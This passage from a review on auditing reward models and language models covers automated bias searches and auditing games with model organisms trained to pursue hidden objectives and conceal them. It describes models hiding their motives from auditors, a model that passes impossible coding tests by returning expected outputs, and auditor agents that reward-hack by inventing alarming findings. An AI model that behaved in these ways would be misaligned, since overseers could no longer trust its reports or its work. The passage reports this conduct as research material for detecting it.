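Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. With $k=9$ and $\bar\phi=0.391$, the result is 2.18 effective votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On questions where all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Most of the questions were about whether one sentence follows from another, but a test on pairs of responses also gave about two effective votes.

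Choosing a judge from a different model family doesn't guarantee unbiased judgments. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) reports that a second model from the same family corrects only part of a judge's bias, and that the best model from another family depends on the bias, so an auditor looking for unknown biases can't use this result to choose one. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) instead adjusts a judge's probabilities after the fact so that they are accurate within many overlapping groups of cases, including some that nobody specified. The method guarantees this accuracy only for groups whose errors show up in its representation of the data.

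Wang and colleagues review the final candidates by hand and remove any that people would not find undesirable. This corrects for a judge that is too strict but not for one that is too lenient, because a bias that the judge shares never reaches the final list. To catch such biases, people would also have to review a random sample of attributes with high $R(A)$ and high $J(A)$.

Human verdicts also have weaknesses. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people were less favourable to jargon and more favourable to lists in the edited pairs than in the ordinary training data. The researchers suggest that isolating an attribute makes people notice it, which leaves it unclear which reaction should be the standard. People also miss errors they do not check for. On questions about events that never happened, invented details raised a Skywork model's score by 2.52 points on average, while Wang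 and colleagues' judge preferred the invented version in only 16% of pairs. A hurried reader who did not look up the event might well have preferred the invented version more often.

An auditor does not need a judge when a question has a known answer. Fein and colleagues set the desired order in advance: a correct answer should score at least as high as a hedged correct one, which should score at least as high as a hedged wrong one, and a confident wrong answer should come last. Any reversal of this order is a fault. But this method works mainly for subjects like mathematics and factual recall, where developers depend least on reward models.

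## Automated searches for unknown reward model biases

Auditors can edit responses to measure a reward model's preference for an attribute, but they must first choose the attribute. A fixed list like that of Jiang and colleagues covers only the attributes its makers thought of. Several groups have therefore tried to automate the choice of attributes.

### Proposing, measuring and mutating attributes

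Wang and colleagues published their search method in February 2026, and it appeared at the machine learning conference ICML later that year. They wrote 20 topics by hand, such as opinions on political figures or drafts of workplace emails, and generated prompts for each. The search runs separately on each topic, here with Skywork-V2-8B as the target:

1. *Sample.* Six language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters answer the prompts, and the reward model scores their responses.
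2. *Propose.* Another language model reads several responses to one prompt, sorted by score, and lists features that are more common in the high-scoring ones. The researchers reverse the scores beforehand, so the prompt asks for features of *low*-scoring responses. This steers the model towards features that people might dislike.
3. *Cluster.* Merging similar proposals leaves 64 attributes.
4. *Measure.* A rewriter adds each attribute to existing responses, which gives the reward model's average preference $R(A)$. Up to 40% of the attributes, those with the lowest values, drop out, but none with a value above zero. The judge then compares the remaining pairs, which gives its win rate $J(A)$. Up to 30% drop out for having the highest win rates, but none with a rate below 0.5.
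5. *Select.* The 16 attributes with the best trade-off between a high $R(A)$ and a low $J(A)$ stay in the search.
6. *Mutate.* A language model writes four variants of each survivor, using the record of how its earlier versions scored. The variants and the survivors go back to step 3, and the next measurement uses a new sample of prompts.

By the end, the search has tested 320 attributes on a topic and keeps at most ten.

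The selection step compares attributes on each measure separately instead of combining the two into one number. Suppose attribute X has a reward gain of 2.0 and a judge win rate of 0.30, Y has 1.0 and 0.05, and Z has 0.9 and 0.20. Y beats Z on both measures because it has a higher reward gain and a lower win rate, but neither X nor Y beats the other on both, so X and Y are selected before Z. The search can therefore keep both a strong reward model preference that the judge mildly disfavors and a weaker one that the judge strongly disfavors.

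Mutation matters because an attribute may be missing from all the sampled responses, in which case a language model has to invent it before anyone can measure it. "Triple spaces between words" descended from three earlier candidates, and none of the sampled responses that the researchers checked contained it. Four other attributes that reached the final test, including the closing phrase "Hope this helps!", were also absent from the responses they checked.

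### What the search found in Skywork-V2-8B

Seventeen candidates from seven topics reached the final test. Rewriters from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each added every attribute to about 250 responses, and Wang and colleagues required evidence from at least two of the three. They sorted the three p-values from smallest to largest, doubled the middle one, $p_{(2)}$, and multiplied by the number of candidates:

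$$p=17\times 2\,p_{(2)}$$

A candidate passed if this number was below 0.01 for both the reward model's preference and the judge's disapproval. For example, p-values of 0.000000001, 0.00001 and 0.4 from the three rewriters would give 0.00034, which is below the threshold even though the third rewriter's p-value is high.

Ten candidates passed for both. The table gives the range over the three rewriters.

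| Topic | Attribute | Reward gain | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | quotation from a named official, without a source | 1.10 to 1.29 | 8–18% |
| AI consciousness | short explanations of terms in brackets | 1.47 to 2.16 | 26–39% |
| AI consciousness | claim to learn continuously | 0.57 to 0.95 | 11–12% |
| Politics | opening claim to be an objective AI | 1.16 to 1.33 | 36–41% |
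| Politics | triple spaces between words | 1.00 to 1.27 | 2% |
| Conspiracy theories | praise for the user's vigilance | 0.24 to 1.05 | 9–36% |
| Conspiracy theories | advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | 2.46 to 3.20 | 17–26% |
| Conspiracy theories | encouragement to gather evidence | −0.17 to 2.08 | 11–55% |
| Unethical requests | checklist for reporting the behaviour | 0.58 to 2.07 | 12–33% |
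| Unethical requests | common mistakes that get people caught | 0.12 to 1.87 | 21–57% |

The gain for triple spaces is two to three times the 0.41 that the researchers found in another measurement on political questions, so the signs in this table are more reliable than the exact sizes.

The seven failures are a good argument for using several rewriters. On requests for TikTok ideas, replacing short, punchy lines with long paragraphs raised the score by 6.37 with one rewriter but by only 0.27 and 0.99 with the other two. This would have looked like the largest bias of all if only the first rewriter had been used. "Hope this helps!" reliably raised scores by about 0.9 on Python questions, but it failed because the judge's preference was exactly neutral.

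Two of the ten successes are weaker than they appear, because the test checks the reward model and the judge separately. For encouragement to gather evidence, the reward model favoured the edits of the OpenAI and Anthropic rewriters, while the judge disliked those of the OpenAI and xAI rewriters. Only the OpenAI rewriter's pairs met both conditions. The same is true of the second weaker success, common mistakes that get people caught. The other eight met both conditions with at least two rewriters.

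The edited pairs also suggest a simpler explanation for some of the results, which is that the reward model may prefer a short refusal with almost any added text to the short refusal alone. Wang and colleagues print three randomly chosen pairs for each of five attributes. Two of these attributes come from the topics of conspiracy theories and unethical requests, and five of their six original responses are refusals, some as short as "I can't help with that." Adding the advice about a mental health professional lengthens that reply from 5 words to 18, although the rewriter was told to keep the length roughly the same. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length instead would test this explanation.

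In one of the researchers' checks on the edits, a language model read pairs of original and rewritten responses and guessed which attribute the rewriter had added. A second model rated the guess as essentially or exactly right in 93% of cases. So the intended change was usually the most noticeable one, but this does not rule out an effect of length.

### The same attribute on other topics

The search found the triple-space bias only on political questions, so Wang and colleagues measured it on all 20 topics. These are some of the results:

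| Topic | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | +2.37 |
| AI consciousness | +2.31 |
| Political opinions | +1.39 |
| Medical advice | +1.09 |
| How-to guides | +0.25 |
| School mathematics | −1.42 |
| Python questions | −2.20 |
| Scientific explanations | −2.34 |
| Workplace emails | −3.68 |

The effect of redundant spacing on the reward was clearly positive on eleven topics, including conspiracy theories, clearly negative on seven, including workplace emails, and uncertain on two. The unweighted average over all 20 is about +0.07, so an auditor who pooled the topics would have concluded that spacing hardly affects the reward.

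The table also shows that the search misses some biases. Triple spaces had a larger effect on questions about conspiracy theories and AI consciousness than on politics, but they are not among the final candidates for either of those first two topics. The search may never have tried them there, or it may have dropped them. A bias missing from a topic's final list may therefore still affect that topic.

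### When the description is a special case

Two of the 17 candidates came from questions about events that never happened. One was the unsourced quotation. A typical edit took a reply that declined to comment on a newspaper's correction and added the quotation "That's false" from an invented editor-in-chief, Jane Doe. The other candidate, a false claim to have searched for the latest information, failed the significance test.

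Wang and colleagues then wrote a broader attribute by hand, covering any invented and subtly false details about the event. They wrote it before seeing the test results, so they could not have tailored it to those results. They also told the rewriters not to turn a refusal into an answer or an answer into a refusal, since that alone could have changed the score. The 2.52-point gain for invented details comes from this broader attribute and is about twice the gain for the unsourced quotation.

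So the search found a real preference but described it too narrowly. If a developer trained the reward model to ignore unsourced quotations, it might still reward invented dates, numbers and names. For this reason, the researchers recommend reading the final attributes and edited pairs by hand. The search has no step that tests whether a broader description would fit better, although mutation sometimes produces one.

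### What the proposal step misses

To see which biases the search might overlook, Wang and colleagues injected known ones. They used three attributes that a simple text pattern can detect: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headers, and lists. The same reward model played both the reward model and the judge. If a response had the attribute, the researchers added a bonus $b$ to its score in one role and subtracted $b$ in the other. They also added random noise to stand for everything else that affects scores:

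$$r_1=r+b\,\mathbb{1}[A]+\varepsilon_1,\qquad r_2=r-b\,\mathbb{1}[A]+\varepsilon_2$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[A]$ is 1 if the response has the attribute and 0 if not. The test covered only the proposal step, and success meant the language model named the right attribute.

For affirmative openings, the model often succeeded even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. But all three attributes are common chatbot habits, so a language model could propose them without learning anything from the scores. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model does not strictly propose attributes that separate high-scoring from low-scoring responses, so it is unclear how well the step would work for a bias that nobody expects.

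How common the attribute was mattered more. The model succeeded most often when a good share of the responses had the attribute and a good share did not. This is easy to understand from the number of responses it reads. If it sees $k$ responses, and each has the attribute with probability $q$, the chance that the group contains both kinds is

$$1-q^k-(1-q)^k$$

With eight responses, that chance is over 99% for an attribute present in half of responses, but about 8% for one present in 1%. Even when the rarer attribute appears, a single example is weak evidence of a pattern.

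Each success rate in the experiment comes from only ten trials, so an observed rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 24% to 76%. The researchers infer that the search probably has not missed any obvious and pervasive bias, which is reasonable for attributes like the three they injected. They also think they have not exhausted the search space, since 13 of the 20 topics produced no final candidate.

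### Whether evolution beats a single large guess

The search is resource-intensive mainly because of the judge, so it matters whether repeated mutation improves the results enough to justify it. Wang and colleagues compared three versions, each of which tested 320 attributes per topic. One ran five rounds with four variants per survivor, another ran three rounds with eight, and a one-shot version tested all 320 at once. The one-shot version also included variants, but the language model wrote them without feedback from measurements.

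Counting biases would favour a version that found ten wordings of the same thing. The researchers therefore sorted the attributes from the strongest to the weakest, left out those with a judge win rate above some threshold, and added up

$$\sum_i R(A_i)\Big(1-\max_{j<i}\,e_i\cdot e_j\Big)$$

where $e_i$ is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of description $i$, scaled to length 1. If an attribute has a reward gain of 2 and a similarity of 0.9 to a stronger one, it adds only 0.2.

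The five-round version did best overall, followed by the three-round and one-shot versions. But each version ran only once, and only six topics produced attributes that passed the filters. Wang and colleagues say that rigorous conclusions would need more runs.

The comparison also does not show why more rounds might help. More rounds may produce better candidates, but they also measure candidates more reliably, since an attribute that survives five rounds has done well on several samples of prompts, whereas the one-shot version selects attributes using a single noisy measurement. Remeasuring the best one-shot attributes on new prompts, without any mutation, would separate these two effects.

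### Training an explainer on the results of edits

A search like this starts from scratch for each topic, so it doesn't get better at proposing attributes from one topic to the next. *RewardExplainer* (September 2026) uses the results of edits to train an explainer that can describe new pairs of responses directly.

He and colleagues first train a small language model to imitate GPT-4o's explanations of why one response scored higher than another. The model then writes several explanations for each of 4,000 new pairs. An explanation succeeds if adding the described behaviour to the lower-scoring response raises its score and removing it from the higher-scoring one lowers that score. The successful explanations for a pair form a chosen set $M^+$, and an equal number of unsuccessful ones form a rejected set $M^-$. Training then minimises

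$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(M^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(M^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(M^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(M^-\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt with its two responses, $\pi$ is the explainer, and $\pi_0$ is the explainer before this stage. The loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss for reward models, but it replaces the score with how much more likely $\pi$ is than $\pi_0$ to write a set of explanations.

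The table gives the percentage of explanations for which both edits moved the score in the expected direction on pairs the explainer had not seen. The last two columns show the best of three explainer models.

| Reward model | Fixed list of attributes | GPT-4o | Imitating GPT-4o | Trained on edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 21.1 | 35.6 | 33.0 | 48.4 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | 23.1 | 35.0 | 27.7 | 41.4 |
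| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2 | 38.1 | 39.9 | 45.3 |

Feedback from the reward model helps. In a separate test on RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues trained one of the explainers three times with different random seeds, and it beat GPT-4o by 5.6 to 6.8 percentage points each time. Even in the best case, though, more than half of the explanations fail.

The test also counts any change in the right direction, however small. If edits moved scores up or down at random, a quarter of explanations would pass. The fixed list does worse than that, probably because some of its explanations describe something that does not distinguish the two responses. In one example, the prompt asks how many legs a MacBook has, and the lower-scoring response answers four. The explanation is that the reward model gives higher scores to clarification that avoids misunderstanding. Adding such a clarification to the wrong answer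 raised its score by 5.6 points, while removing it from the correct answer lowered that score by only 0.3. Given this gap, the first edit may have done more than add a clarification, such as correcting the mistake.

Explanations of single pairs do not directly reveal general preferences, so He and colleagues grouped the explanations for 100 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B into 15 broad ones. Some of these describe opposing preferences. According to the list, the model favours direct answers with little digression, but also answers that go beyond the question to add background and wider implications. Both may be true on different prompts, but the list does not specify which preference applies to which prompts.

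To find biases, the researchers used human choices in place of a judge. From 50 pairs, they kept an explanation only if the reward model had disagreed with the human choice and both edits had worked. After grouping, six candidate biases remained for RM-Mistral-7B:

- padding that repeats the answer
- polished, expert-sounding language
- restating the user's own context
- adding neighbouring topics that nobody asked about
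- more assertive wording, such as "you should expect" for "you can expect"
- precise statements of confidence, such as "80–90% confidence"

A working pair of edits shows that the behaviour affects the score, but not that it is why the person preferred the other response. Some of the human choices will also be noise. So passing this filter is weaker evidence of a bias than a judge's verdict on pairs that differ only in the attribute.

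### Whether the discovered biases help with repairs

He and colleagues used the discovered behaviours to make the edited pairs for retraining. After checks by GPT-4o, between 528 and 811 pairs remained for each model. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary pairs.

On their main test of resistance to reward hacking, the control, retraining on ordinary data alone, produced most of the improvement, but the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues gives stronger evidence that the edited pairs help. Each cell below gives the score before retraining, after retraining on ordinary data, and after retraining with the edited pairs.

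| Reward model | Resistance to judgment biases | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 62.6, 65.1, 70.4 | 58.6, 59.4, 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 69.0, 70.1, 74.5 | 63.5, 61.6, 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | 75.8, 76.4, 76.6 | 70.7, 71.5, 70.3 |

Ordinary data produced only about a third of the improvement in resistance to biases for the first model and about a fifth for the second. The edited pairs added almost nothing for Skywork, which was more resistant to begin with. General accuracy changed little in any of the models.

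These results are evidence that training on such edits can help, but they don't show that the search was necessary. Padding, polish and assertive wording are already widely suspected of biasing reward models, and a developer could have inserted them without an explainer. A second control, with biases taken from a published list, would show how much the discovery step contributed.

### Patterns written as code

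*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) has a language model write each candidate pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. For example, the code for triple spaces would check whether a response contains three spaces in a row. Code gives the same answer every time and takes very little compute to run, so a search can test each pattern on a whole dataset instead of a few dozen prompts.

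The method first looks for patterns that go with a label, such as "chosen" or "rejected". It measures this by the odds ratio. If a pattern appears in 20 of 100 chosen responses and 5 of 100 rejected ones, the odds ratio is

$$\frac{20/80}{5/95}=4.75$$

Each pattern must pass a significance test, corrected for the number of tests, on one part of the data and then pass again on another part. This guards against coincidences, which are inevitable when a language model proposes hundreds of patterns.

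For text classifiers, the method then removes the pattern from the text and checks whether the prediction changes. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the pattern with the highest odds ratio (10.0) paired words like "always" in one sentence with words like "never" in the other, but neither of the two classifiers relied on it. Another pattern, in which the two sentences shared more than two words, had an odds ratio of only 3.5 but the largest effect on predictions.

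Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on RewardBench 2, but without the editing step and without a reward model. The patterns therefore describe how the benchmark's chosen responses differ from its rejected ones:

- In the safety questions, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161, and essentially every response with the pattern was a chosen one.
- In the part that tests whether a response stays on the question, length and formatting marked the rejected responses. Nine of the ten strongest patterns did not depend on particular words.
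- In mathematics, an opening in the style of a teacher went with the chosen response, and in factual questions the telling pattern was section headers.
- In the part that tests precise instruction following, none of 95 candidate patterns survived.

The paper overstates its results by presenting these as known reward model biases that the search recovered. A refusal may well be the right answer to a dangerous request, and the search didn't use a reward model. The results do show that a reward model could get some of its benchmark score from surface patterns, much as Chen's simple rules could score well without using a description. The score on the safety questions, for example, partly measures whether a reward model favors responses that contain apologies.

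The method would become an audit if the labels were the reward model's own choices and edited pairs confirmed the patterns. It is limited because, as Ravuru and Srivastava note, such code expressions cannot capture topic, style or meaning. For example, a line of code can count headers but not detect an invented quotation from an official.

### Scoring every possible token

All of these methods depend on a language model to suggest what to test. In 2025, Christian and colleagues introduced a search that avoids this by using every token in the vocabulary as a complete response to a prompt. The reward model scores them all, and the researchers identify the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens.

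An exhaustive search covers every possible one-token response. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this takes 128,000 scores per prompt, which is feasible, but covering every two-token response would take about 16 billion. Brute force therefore cannot extend the method to much longer responses, and one-word replies are unlike most of the responses that a reward model learns from or scores in practice.

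*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) combined this search with word lists from psychology to compare the values that different reward models favour. These values differed systematically depending on which base model, such as Llama or Gemma, the reward model was built from. The researchers found matching differences in the base models' word probabilities. The differences appeared again when they trained their own reward models on different base models while controlling for the source and amount of preference data.

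A search of the preference data would not find a preference inherited in this way, while a search of the reward model's scores could.

### Rare attributes, narrow topics and biases without a name

How often an attribute occurs limits some searches much more than others. He and colleagues looked for biases in 50 pairs. If an attribute distinguishes the responses in 1% of pairs, the chance that even one of the 50 contains it is

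$$1-0.99^{50}\approx 0.39$$

and the explainer would still have to notice it. The evolutionary search can invent a missing attribute and then add it to as many responses as it needs, so rarity is a problem for the proposal and not for the measurement. Code can scan a million ordinary responses for a phrase that occurs in one of every ten thousand, but only after something has proposed the phrase. The single-token search ignores frequency altogether. It is the natural way to look for the accident that Lambert describes, in which a reward model gives high scores to rare tokens.

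A bias may also be hard to find because an attribute, though common, affects scores only on prompts about certain topics. Searching each topic separately helped Wang and colleagues with this problem, but the auditor has to choose the topics. Their 20 topics include dream interpretation and TikTok ideas but not, for instance, legal advice or translation. An auditor running a single-token search also has to choose the prompts, and words that score well after one question may not score well after another.

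The hardest biases to find are those that no language model proposes. Reversing the scores and mutating the survivors both widen the range of attributes that the evolutionary search tries. Few people would have suggested triple spaces, for example, but even that attribute is easy to put into words. Features from a sparse autoencoder could in principle supply candidates from the reward model's own computation. Wang and colleagues tried this early on with less success, although they think it deserves further study. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) uses the reward model as its own adversary to expose failures, without anyone first specifying attributes. An explainer could then look for what those failures have in common.

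The table compares the searches on three biases. Only the first two entries in the first row are reported results. The others are expectations based on how each method works.

| Search | Triple spaces in political answers | Invented details | Bonus for one rare token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutated attributes | found | found as a special case | only if a model suggests it |
| Explainer trained on edits | unlikely, since ordinary responses lack them | possible, if a sampled pair differs in this way | unlikely in 50 pairs |
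| Patterns written as code | only if the data contain them | no | yes, if suggested and present in the data |
| Every single token | no | no | yes, for the prompts tested |

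## Audits of models with planted preferences

Nobody has a complete list of the biases in a real reward model, so researchers can't tell how many a search missed. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem for one step of their search by adding known bonuses to a reward model's scores. Researchers who audit whole language models use a similar approach on a larger scale. They train a behaviour into a model, usually train the model not to admit to it, and then give the model to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is. The share of audits that correctly identify the behaviour measures how well the auditors' methods work on that kind of model.

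### A model taught what reward models supposedly like

The best-known game of this kind comes from Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a model one hidden motive that would produce dozens of odd habits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later used a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5, describe two stages of training:

1. The model trained on synthetic documents about an invented study from the University of Oxford. The study lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and others are dangerous, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor.
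2. Further training, partly by reinforcement learning, taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

The other five preferences served as a test, because the model had seen them in the documents but had not been trained to act on them. If it acts on them anyway, it has probably picked up a general tendency to do whatever it has learned that reward models score highly, rather than 47 separate habits.

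The number of preferences varies between accounts. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) work from documents that describe 52 preferences but use only 51, 46 for training and five for testing. The missing preference is probably the supposed dislike of responses that admit to flaws in a model's training. They handle it separately, when they teach the model to conceal its motive. Including it restores the counts to 47 for training and 52 in total.

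In this game, auditors examine a policy that pursues reward model biases, not a reward model. No real reward model needs to have any of the 52 preferences. Auditors win by tracing the policy's habits to what it has learned about reward models, without having to measure a score.

Four teams audited the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three of them found the hidden motive. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, unusual ways of prompting the model, and searches of its training data. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data. With only one such team, it is unclear whether lack of access or lack of skill caused the failure, but later work with automated auditors also suggests that access matters.

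### The open replication

Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B so that anyone could audit it. After training on the same documents, the model wrote several responses to each prompt. A language model counted how many of the supposed preferences each response satisfied, and this count was the reward. The researchers then trained the Llama model to favour the two highest-scoring responses over the two lowest.

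This increased how often the model acted on the five held-out preferences. When the researchers instead trained it only to imitate high-scoring responses, it acted on those preferences less often than before. A stricter test put news articles in the prompt, one of which attributed a new preference either to reward models or to somebody else, such as an academic reviewer. A model that pursues reward should follow the preference more often when the article attributes it to reward models. This difference grew by 11 percentage points over training in the original Haiku model, but only slightly in the Llama replication, where the uncertainty ranges largely overlapped. The evidence for a general motive to pursue reward is therefore weaker in the replication, which most outside researchers use.

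The replication is better at concealment than the original model. Marks and colleagues got around their model's training in two ways. Having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply revealed information about reward model biases in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a third-person text about the assistant did so in 11.4%. Sheshadri and colleagues got almost no such information from the replication with either method.

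The researchers found a trace of the planted preferences in one sparse autoencoder feature. It fired when the model added a country's population in brackets, wrote a needless decimal place or recommended a film, and also on the documents about the Oxford study. In the original Llama, the same feature fires mostly on text about chemistry and technology. An explainer that read only ordinary activating texts would probably have labelled it "technical content", giving an auditor little reason to look further. The researchers already knew which preferences had been planted when they found the feature among the 20 most active on their own training prompts, and they are unsure whether it would have helped an auditing team.

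In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) had more success by getting the replication to review its own answers. They trained a small set of extra weights to write an honest review, and switched them on only after the model had finished answering. The best version flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a supposed bias and passed 95.3% of the others. Without the extra weights, the model flagged none. An ordinary Llama flagged 46.1% of the same answers just by reading them. The reviews also often named the invented preference, which the ordinary Llama could not have known.

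The test was easier than an audit because half of the answers exploited a bias. If only 1% did, the reviewer would correctly flag about 97 of 10,000 answers and wrongly flag about 465, so about one flag in six would be right. The researchers also trained each version only once and reported the result from the best of several review prompts.

### Agents in place of human teams

An automated auditor can repeat an auditing game from scratch, whereas human auditors can play only once because they then know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave an agent tools for chatting with the model, searching its training data and inspecting its features. A single agent found the hidden motive in 13% of attempts. It often fixed on an early hypothesis, so the researchers also ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised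 the success rate to 42%. They had used the same game to develop the agent, so it may succeed less often on a model they had never seen.

The agents relied heavily on interpretability tools and on searching the training data. The search gave them an unrealistic advantage in this game because some training documents state the answer, and no such documents exist for a bias that arises in ordinary training. Even the sparse autoencoder helped only if its own training data included those documents, which suggests that it worked partly as another way to search them.

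Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether agents could succeed without the training data. They trained a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, on general text that did not mention the study. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the original game. In a typical success, the agent asked for something like a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and then read descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. Anthropic reports success rates of 12% to 15% with these descriptions, and below 3% without them, even when the agent had other interpretability tools. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text did not help.

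Some of the researchers' choices favoured the method. They read activations from a layer where earlier work on this model had found a feature for reward model bias. Explanations from autoencoders trained on a later layer often mentioned individual preferences but not reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the target, so it too had learned about the Oxford study and could mention it from its own weights rather than from the activation. This matters less here than it would for a claim about one answer, because the verbalizer could only have got that knowledge from the target.

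The descriptions helped agents connect a habit to its cause, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found no significant increase in the number of habits agents discovered, a serious limitation for anyone who wants a list of biases. Agents given only the early training documents did better than agents given all the training data. The latter mostly searched the later stages of training, where they expected such a problem to come from, and missed the early documents.

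### Comparing a model with its earlier self

*Diff Mining* does not require an auditor to ask the right question, or any question at all. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from as both read ordinary web text. At each position, a language model gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a score $\ell^v$, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. The method computes the change

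$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

and keeps the 100 tokens with the largest increases. It then counts how often each token makes the list over about 1,000 texts with 30 positions each. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a token would make the list about 23 times by chance. Tokens that appear far more often point to something in the fine-tuning.

On the Llama replication, the most frequent tokens were forms of "AI", followed by "Kotlin", "chocolate", "aluminum", "atomic" and "decimal". Each matches a planted preference, such as including chocolate in recipes or giving an element's atomic number in brackets. Kocher and colleagues connect tokens on the list to at least a third of the 52 preferences, although the model had been trained to conceal them. With Spanish or multilingual text, the list also included colour words, which match a held-out preference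 for colour words in Spanish answers.

A matching token identifies only the topic of a preference. "JavaScript" matches a supposed dislike of semicolons in JavaScript code, but an auditor who saw only that token would not know to look at semicolons, or whether the model favoured or avoided them. The researchers also had the list of preferences in front of them when they made these matches. With 52 preferences covering food, sport, chemistry and a dozen programming languages, some tokens would match by luck. A good placebo test would be to match the same tokens to 52 preferences that nobody had planted.

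The colour words also raise the possibility that the list reflects what the model read more than how it behaves, because the model learned the held-out preferences only from the documents. An auditor can still use such a list to plan experiments, and Kocher and colleagues recommend it as a first step. The method would need some adaptation for a reward model, which does not predict tokens.

### AuditBench

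One model with one motive is a narrow basis for comparing tools, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four models, one for each combination of two ways of teaching the behaviour and two ways of teaching the model to conceal it. The behaviours include flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

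Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from documents that describe a model with that behaviour. In the weaker form of concealment training, the models imitated answers that did not reveal the behaviour. In the stronger form, they also trained on confessions as examples of what to avoid. Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on documents confessed in about 51% of tests before concealment training and about 2% after the stronger form.

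The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always hold ordinary conversations with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if a language model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. Each condition had 896 runs, 16 per target.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
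| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the target to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| User messages written by the target, with varied contexts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Openings that the target's answer must start with, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, a general-purpose auditing program | 30.9% |
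| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

With ten guesses, an agent could always list two common faults, flattery and excessive deference, and succeed on eight of the 56 models, or 14%, without learning anything about them. Every tool had the same number of guesses, so the comparison between tools is more informative than the absolute success rates.

How the researchers planted a behaviour mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with weaker concealment training, and 22.2% on models trained on conversations with stronger concealment training. On the second group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Asking a model to continue raw text works especially well when the model learned its behaviour from raw text, so part of that tool's lead comes from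 how the benchmark was built.

Tools that use a model's internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training. On models given the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. The benchmark's three best tools all need a target that writes text, which a reward model doesn't do, so auditors of reward models can't simply adopt them.

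### When an agent has the evidence and misses it

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested their tools without the agent by checking whether a tool's output contained good evidence of the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents underused some tools. In two thirds of the runs where an agent could have the target continue raw text, the agent never did. When agents could choose the opening words of the target's answer, they often chose words the target would probably have used anyway. The helper model made up for much of this by writing many varied inputs at once.

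Other tools misled agents. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and agents spent their time investigating these. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the target about a third as many questions as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from them, such as self-preservation.

Agents sometimes saw the right evidence but didn't work out what it meant. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was close to the answer, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for the cheat. In a more successful case, features about AI governance helped agents detect a bias against AI regulation in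 eight of 16 runs, up from one. Activation oracles raised the number to 14, and two of the tools with a helper model raised it to 15.

The gap matters for every score that measures a description on its own. A description may predict a feature's activations well and still be useless to an auditor who has to pick it out of hundreds and guess why it matters. The researchers think the gap may narrow as agents become more capable, and the agents of late 2026 are far more capable than Haiku 4.5. These results are therefore better evidence that the gap exists than of how large it is now.

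### Auditors that learn to find faults

Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Haiku 4.5 on auditing games to make it a better auditing agent. For the training targets, they used system prompts to instruct models to behave in some undesirable way, which is much quicker than fine-tuning a new model for every behaviour.

The first two rewards used to train the auditors were simple, and both led to reward hacking. One was a judge's rating of how concerning the audit's findings were, on ordinary models without planted behaviours. The other was a yes-or-no reward on targets with a planted behaviour. The auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions they had not established, and some pressed the target until it confessed. The first reward favoured alarming findings whether or not they were justified. Under the second,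 every target had something wrong with it, so an auditor could always correctly claim that there was a problem.

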